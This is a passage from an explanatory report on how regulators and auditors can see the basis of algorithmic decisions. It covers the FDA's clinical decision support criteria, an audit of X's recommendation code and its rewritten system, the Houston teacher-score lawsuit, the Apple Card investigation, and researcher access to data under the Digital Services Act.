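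The FDA comes closer to asking for the drivers of an individual recommendation than the bank supervisors or the AI Act's logging rules do. But its guidance doesn't specify how a developer should identify the key variables, or how closely they must match what the model computed. A developer might try to satisfy the criterion by giving doctors a list of SHAP values for a neural network's output. Since SHAP tools often give different results for the same output, the list could look complete but depend largely on which tool the developer chose.

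It is also doubtful whether doctors will do the review that justifies the exemption. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, rather than what they actually do, and in most experiments seeing the drivers of a recommendation did little to improve people's decisions. The FDA recognises the risk of automation bias and suggests that some developers may need to test their products with users. Making such tests routine for learned models would strengthen the case for the exemption.

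### What the FDA relaxed in 2026

In its main change of January 2026, the FDA relaxed its reading of the third criterion to allow software that gives a single recommendation more explicitly, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Such software may still legally be a device, and the FDA could change its enforcement policy.

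The FDA was less lenient about urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency moved its limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, with much the same effect. The FDA reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions can't review the basis of a recommendation. The National Law Review found a leftover reference to urgency under the third criterion, and the FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete such references.

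Covington also points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", though the examples give some idea. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can benefit from the new policy, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours can't. The additive pneumonia model would be a difficult case. It could show a doctor that asthma was lowering a patient's predicted risk, which is the kind of error that independent review should catch. But if the FDA regards the decision to send a pneumonia patient home as time-critical, the model is a device no matter how readable it is.

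### What the FDA means by "pattern"

In the first criterion, a pattern means multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal or from equipment that acquires signals. The term describes the software's input, regardless of whether the software uses machine learning to find patterns.

| Input | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| One blood glucose result from a laboratory | Medical information |
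| Readings from a continuous glucose monitor | Pattern |
| Vital signs taken at separate appointments | Generally not a pattern |
| Hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Pattern |
| Five successive intervals between heartbeats | Pattern |
| Genetic sequence | Pattern |

A neural network that uses only a patient's age, diagnosis and single laboratory results can meet the first criterion, though it may fail the fourth. A one-line rule that averages readings from a continuous glucose monitor fails the first criterion, even though anyone could check it. The FDA accepts a continuum between a single measurement and a continuous stream, and gives examples instead of a numerical limit. Developers whose data fall in between will have to compare their product with those examples or ask the agency.

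### Who sees the record

The table compares the main rules. "Black box" here means a model that is too complex to follow, not one that its owner keeps secret.

| Rule | Who sees the record | What it must show | Can a black box comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider and deployer; authorities when they investigate | Events that reveal risks, major changes and problems in use | Yes |
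| AI Act, Article 13 (same dates) | Deployer | Purpose, accuracy, limits, oversight and how to interpret outputs | Probably, if the deployer can interpret its outputs |
| SR 26-2 (not enforceable) | Bank's validators and managers; bank examiners | Design choices, assumptions, tests and outcomes | Yes, with interpretability measures or benchmarking; generative and agentic AI are outside its scope |
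| OSFI E-23 (from May 2027) | Institution's reviewers and managers; OSFI | Inventory, risk ratings and independent reviews | Yes, with controls that match its risk |
| FDA's fourth criterion | Health professional | Inputs, method, data, study results and key variables for the patient | Only if the professional can review the basis of its recommendations; otherwise it is a device |

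## What do inspections of deployed systems find?

Inspectors of deployed systems learn the most when they can see records of individual cases, which companies rarely hand over unless the law requires it. Published code can show which mechanisms a system contains, but usually not which ones drove a particular recommendation.

The social network X has published code for its default "For You" feed several times since 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, audited the September 2025 version. Their audit doesn't cover the separate, rewritten system that X released in January 2026. They had begun work before that release, and X's help pages still referred to the older code.

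Audits like theirs are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of online platforms' algorithms. Only one, a study of news apps, examined the source code. The others mostly used a system's outputs to infer how it worked.

### From the feed back to its sources

The September 2025 release has about 615,000 lines of code, spread over dozens of services. Reading all of it would take too long, and would still miss the weights, thresholds and prompts that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore worked backwards from what users see:

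1. They listed the components that X described as live or new in its help pages and official posts. They used these statements only to decide where to look.
2. They started at the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each component on the list.
3. They checked *reachability*, which means whether the feed's code ever calls the component, and set aside anything it doesn't call.
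4. They traced every signal a component uses back to its origin, until the trail either ended inside the release or left it.
5. They graded each component and recorded every point where the trail left the release, which they call a *dead end*.

This amounts to reconstructing decision provenance, the chain of inputs behind a decision, from the outside. The grades have four tiers:

| Tier | What an auditor can see | Example |
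|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | Formula for an account's reputation score |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the live numbers | Discount on posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow (0.75 in the code, but X can override it) |
| III. Interface only | The call to an outside service and the signals it returns | Component that attaches labels from Grok, X's language model, to each post |
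| IV. Opaque | Only a name | Internal table of "evergreen" posts |

The reputation formula shows how little a fully inspectable component may reveal. It starts from PageRank, a measure of how well connected an account is in the network of follows, and calculates

reputation = 130 + 5.21 · ln(PageRank)

rounded and limited to between 0 and 100. Anyone can work out that an account with ten times the PageRank of another scores about 12 points more, before some later adjustments. But the score then goes into a ranking model that X hasn't released, so nobody outside the company can tell what those 12 points are worth.

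### A paying user's reply

Bekavac and Mayer followed one post through the code, a reply by an account that has a blue checkmark and that the viewer doesn't follow. X sells the checkmark as part of a subscription. The feed draws on about 1,700 candidate posts each time someone opens it.

| Stage | What happens to the reply | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Finding posts | A service picks it from about 35 sources of posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow | II and III |
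| Early filters | It must be under 48 hours old, not a duplicate and new to the viewer | I |
| Adding information | Outside services supply the author's checkmark, a score for the viewer's likely interest and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels | III |
| Ranking | A model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the code combines them into a score | III for the model, II for the weights |
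| Late filters | If switched on, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violent | II, using labels from III |
| Assembly | The feed combines it with advertisements and suggestions at fixed positions | I, except for a video carousel in IV |

At the ranking stage, the reply's score is

0.75 × 0.75 × Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that the viewer will take action k, such as liking or answering the reply, and wₖ is the weight X gives that action. The code applies one factor of 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and another because the post is a reply. Together they multiply the score by 0.5625. To score the same as an original post by someone the viewer follows, the reply needs a weighted sum about 1.78 times as high.

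That calculation relies on the code's default discounts, which X may have changed. X can't be using the default weights, because all 30 are 0.0 and every post would score zero. An auditor can therefore see that X has a way to penalise replies from strangers, but not how large the penalty is, or whether X values a like more than a reply.

The effect of Twitter's paid checkmark is even harder to assess. In March 2023 the code multiplied a paying author's score by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for those who didn't. The checkmark was a driver with a stated effect on the score but not on the audience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that reach could rise less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post.

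The multipliers were gone by September 2025. The code now passes the checkmark to Navi as one input among many, and Navi may raise or lower the score because of it. The release also includes an older service that puts paying accounts first by default, and the push notification code still calls it.

### Thirteen dead ends

The trail left the released code at 13 points:

| What is missing | What an auditor can't learn | Tier |
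|---|---|---|
| The Navi ranking model | How it scores posts, and how much the checkmark and Grok's labels count | III |
| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model that is off by default | Whether and how it ranks posts | III |
| Services that supply interest-similarity scores | How a viewer's interests affect ranking | III |
| Data and settings for the reputation score | How reputation affects ranking | II |
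| Grok's prompts and model | How Grok produces its labels | III |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | The full set of labels, including political ones | IV |
| Grok's topic codes | Which topic each score refers to | III |
| The source of the evergreen table | What makes a post "evergreen" | IV |
| The process that fills the evergreen video index | Which videos X can retrieve regardless of age | III |
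| The source of gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | How accounts get them | IV |
| The product behind the video carousel | How it finds, filters and ranks videos | IV |
| Live values of the 30 weights | Which kinds of engagement X rewards | II |
| Live on/off switches | Which components run at all | II |

Some of these gaps have a reasonable explanation. Spammers who knew the exact moderation thresholds could stay just below them, and X treats its ranking methods as trade secrets. But outsiders can't judge from the release whether those reasons justify a particular gap.

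The gaps also differ in how easily X could close them. The last two rows are lists of numbers and switches, which X could publish without revealing a model. Publishing them would show what the feed rewards, at least on that day.

Grok's labels are a bigger problem because the code can attach 13 pieces of information from Grok to each post, including whether it is spam or low quality, but doesn't define either term. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Meta's AI agent Muse, whose "safety blocklist" included the websites of the BBC, the New York Times and the Associated Press.

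Grok can also label a post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations. The audit found that no filter or ranking input in the released code uses it. But if X turns on a switch that is off by default, the system logs how many left, right and neutral posts it served to each viewer, along with the viewer's user ID. Services outside the release could read those logs. Bekavac and Mayer think this comes close to processing sensitive personal data under the GDPR, and would want to know whether the switch is on in the live system and what else uses the data.

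Publishing Grok's prompts and model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Grok might label the same post differently on another run. Grok labels each post once and X stores the result, so an investigator would need that stored label, just as the lender in the earlier example must keep the summary its loan officer read.

### Code that nothing calls

The reachability check prevented some mistakes. When X rebuilt the feed in 2025, it left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. These pipelines refer to 36 parameters that look like dead ends because the 2025 code doesn't define them. Bekavac and Mayer found all 36 in the July 2023 version.

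One of them let posts by verified authors reach strangers without the usual sign of interest from the viewer's network. Others controlled filters against "competitor" accounts and links. Someone who searched the 2025 release for the word "competitor" could have accused X of suppressing rivals, although no pipeline for the current feed used those filters. Bekavac and Mayer write that they would have made such errors themselves without the check.

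The check follows the connections in the published code, but X may run something different. In March 2023 Elon Musk, who owns X, said the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. The public repository has had two substantive updates since its first release. The audit is therefore strong evidence of what the published code contains, but much weaker evidence of what X's users saw.

### The rewritten system

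X (2026) states in the documentation it maintains alongside the new system's code that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A *hand-engineered feature* is an input that a programmer defined, such as the reputation score. A new version of Phoenix instead learns what interests people from their histories of likes, replies and shares.

Phoenix works in two steps. To find posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, one network turns the viewer's data and history into a list of numbers u, and another turns each post into a list v. The system retrieves the posts with the highest values of

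u · v = Σ uⱼvⱼ

A *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind most language models, then reads the viewer's history and predicts how likely the viewer is to take each of 15 actions on every post. The system weights these predictions and combines them into a score, as the older system did. Some of the actions, such as blocking the author or reporting the post, lower the score.

Candidate posts can't affect each other's predictions, so an investigator with the model and the viewer's history could rescore one disputed post without knowing which other posts the model scored with it.

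Hand-written rules outside the model still lower the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjust the scores of posts from strangers, and remove old posts and those from blocked accounts. But inside the ranking model, an auditor can no longer see even the names of possible drivers. The September 2025 code at least showed that reputation and the checkmark went into Navi. A transformer that reads whole histories may well predict engagement better, since it can find patterns nobody thought to define, but an auditor won't find those patterns named in the code.

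The January release omitted the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It also lacked a trained model and any information about the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and didn't allow real auditing.

Later releases addressed part of this criticism. In May, X added a small, trained, two-layer version of Phoenix and a program that runs retrieval and ranking together. Outsiders could now watch the process run, though not with the model that ranks their own feeds. X also added code for placing advertisements and for classifying posts, for example as spam.

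The release of 13 August made the published code 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the new code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report.

Suppose Phoenix predicts that a viewer has a 10 percent chance of liking a post, a 2 percent chance of replying and a 0.01 percent chance of reporting it. Leaving out the other actions, the score is

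0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.127

If the viewer doesn't follow the author, a factor of 0.75 lowers this score to 0.095. If the viewer and author follow each other and the post isn't a reply or repost, the weight on a reply rises from 5 to 20 and the score becomes 0.427. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the same 0.75 discount for replies by people the viewer follows, but doesn't make clear whether a stranger's reply gets it once or twice, so the audit's figure of 0.5625 shouldn't be carried over to the new system.

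The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. People misread them almost at once, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The weight on reports has to be large to have any effect because reports are rare.

The published weights let readers inspect the last step of the calculation, but the probabilities used in that step come from the model. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X let outside researchers train and run Phoenix before the release. This is good evidence that the code works, but a model the researchers trained themselves could give the example post a 4 percent chance of a reply where X's live model gives 2 percent.

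*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, says X left out the live model's trained weights and replaced several severity cut-offs with the placeholder 9.99. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks X's rules, to keep people from using them to evade moderation.

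| | September 2025 code, which the audit covers | New system after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All 0.0, live values withheld | Published |
| Ranking model | Withheld | Design and a small trained version published, live model withheld |
| Grok's prompts | Withheld | Withheld |
| Labels on a user's own posts | Not provided | Available to some users |

The last row refers to "Under the Hood", a pilot tool for a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted ten times in the past month. Users can download the labels X applied to their account or posts during that period. This small file is more useful than the rest of the release in one respect, because it records what happened to an actual account. A user whose posts have stopped reaching people can check for a spam label, but can't find out why Grok applied it.

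Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes, as several commenters on Slashdot complained. X could give a regulator a fingerprint of the live model and settings, as the lender did earlier, but the regulator would still need access to X's servers to check that the fingerprint matched what was running.

### Houston's teacher scores

Teachers in Houston, Texas, had neither the code nor enough records to check the scores their school district used in decisions about whose contracts to end. The scores came from EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher has raised pupils' test results. A teachers' union and several teachers sued, and a federal court ruled on the district's request to decide the case without a trial in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

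The district had the test results and the finished scores, but SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets and refused to show them to the district or the teachers. According to the court's opinion, the district admitted that it didn't check the scores and that a teacher who tried to reproduce one would necessarily fail. The teachers' expert witness saw far more of the code than any teacher could, and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

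Mistakes were also hard to correct. EVAAS calculated all the district's scores together, so changing one teacher's data meant paying for a new analysis that could alter everyone else's score. A teacher who found that her score was based on the wrong pupils might therefore not get it recalculated.

The judge rejected the argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all. But he let the teachers go to trial on the claim that the district had denied them due process, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them fired. He also noted that a court could overturn the district's policy without forcing SAS to reveal its secrets. The case settled later that year without anyone establishing whether any teacher's score was wrong, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

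### The Apple Card inquiry

A New York regulator with access to a lender's records could settle the question the Houston case left open. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar gaps, and many people suspected the algorithm discriminated against women.

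The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card, and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in 2021. The department examined the bank's policies and its data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, and interviewed people who had complained. It found no unlawful discrimination in a statistical comparison of men and women with similar credit characteristics.

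The bank's records also let the department look at individual complaints. The bank could identify the factors behind each decision, such as credit scores, debts and income. Many couples had assumed that shared finances would give them equal limits. But a wife who is only an authorised user of her husband's card may have a much thinner credit history than he does, even if they pay the bills together.

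The department criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. When applicants complained, staff couldn't explain the decisions, although the bank had the reasons on file. Lenders must keep such reasons to produce the reason codes in refusal letters, and these records probably made the investigation easier.

The department's inquiry settled the question that mattered to applicants, which was whether the bank had broken fair lending law in the cases it covered. Because the data and the model stayed confidential, the public can't repeat the analysis, and anyone who doubts the result has to decide whether to trust the department. Anyone can check Bekavac and Mayer's findings against the published code, but Bekavac and Mayer couldn't determine whether a checkmark helps a post.

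### Legal access to X's records

European law could give researchers the evidence that X's code lacks. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has extra rules for very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Bekavac and Mayer summarise three duties that matter here:

- **Article 27** requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language.
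- **Article 38** requires very large platforms to offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't use profiling.
- **Article 40** gives approved researchers access to non-public data they need to assess *systemic risks*, such as harm to elections or public health. Regulators can also require a platform to explain the design and logic of its system.

Under Article 27, the viewer who sees a stranger's reply might learn that engagement predictions affect the ranking, but not why this reply appeared. Article 38 lets the viewer avoid the personalised feed altogether but doesn't give them an explanation. Article 40, the most promising for an investigator, neither mentions source code nor rules it out. X published its code voluntarily; the DSA didn't require it to.

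Platforms don't always provide the access the law requires. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, which concerned its failure to give researchers the required access to data, its advertising records, and the design of its checkmark, which looked like a sign of verified identity but was for sale. The decision didn't cover ranking, so it left open whether buying a checkmark also brings a larger audience.

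Studies of X's outputs have the opposite limitation to the code audit. They measured what people saw but didn't show which part of the system was responsible. Bekavac and Mayer cite Twitter's own research, which found that its algorithm boosted mainstream right-wing politics more than left-wing politics in six of seven countries. In a randomised experiment, ranking by engagement amplified emotional posts that were hostile to other groups. The cause of either result might be the choice of candidate posts, the weights or the ranking model.

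For each question their inspection could not answer, Bekavac and Mayer propose a request that researchers could make under Article 40. To find out what the checkmark does, researchers would ask X to score matched posts once with the checkmark and once without, and to hand over the live settings and the history of its experiments. A lender can run the same kind of test on its own black-box model. The test does not require public code, but someone must be able to make X run it.
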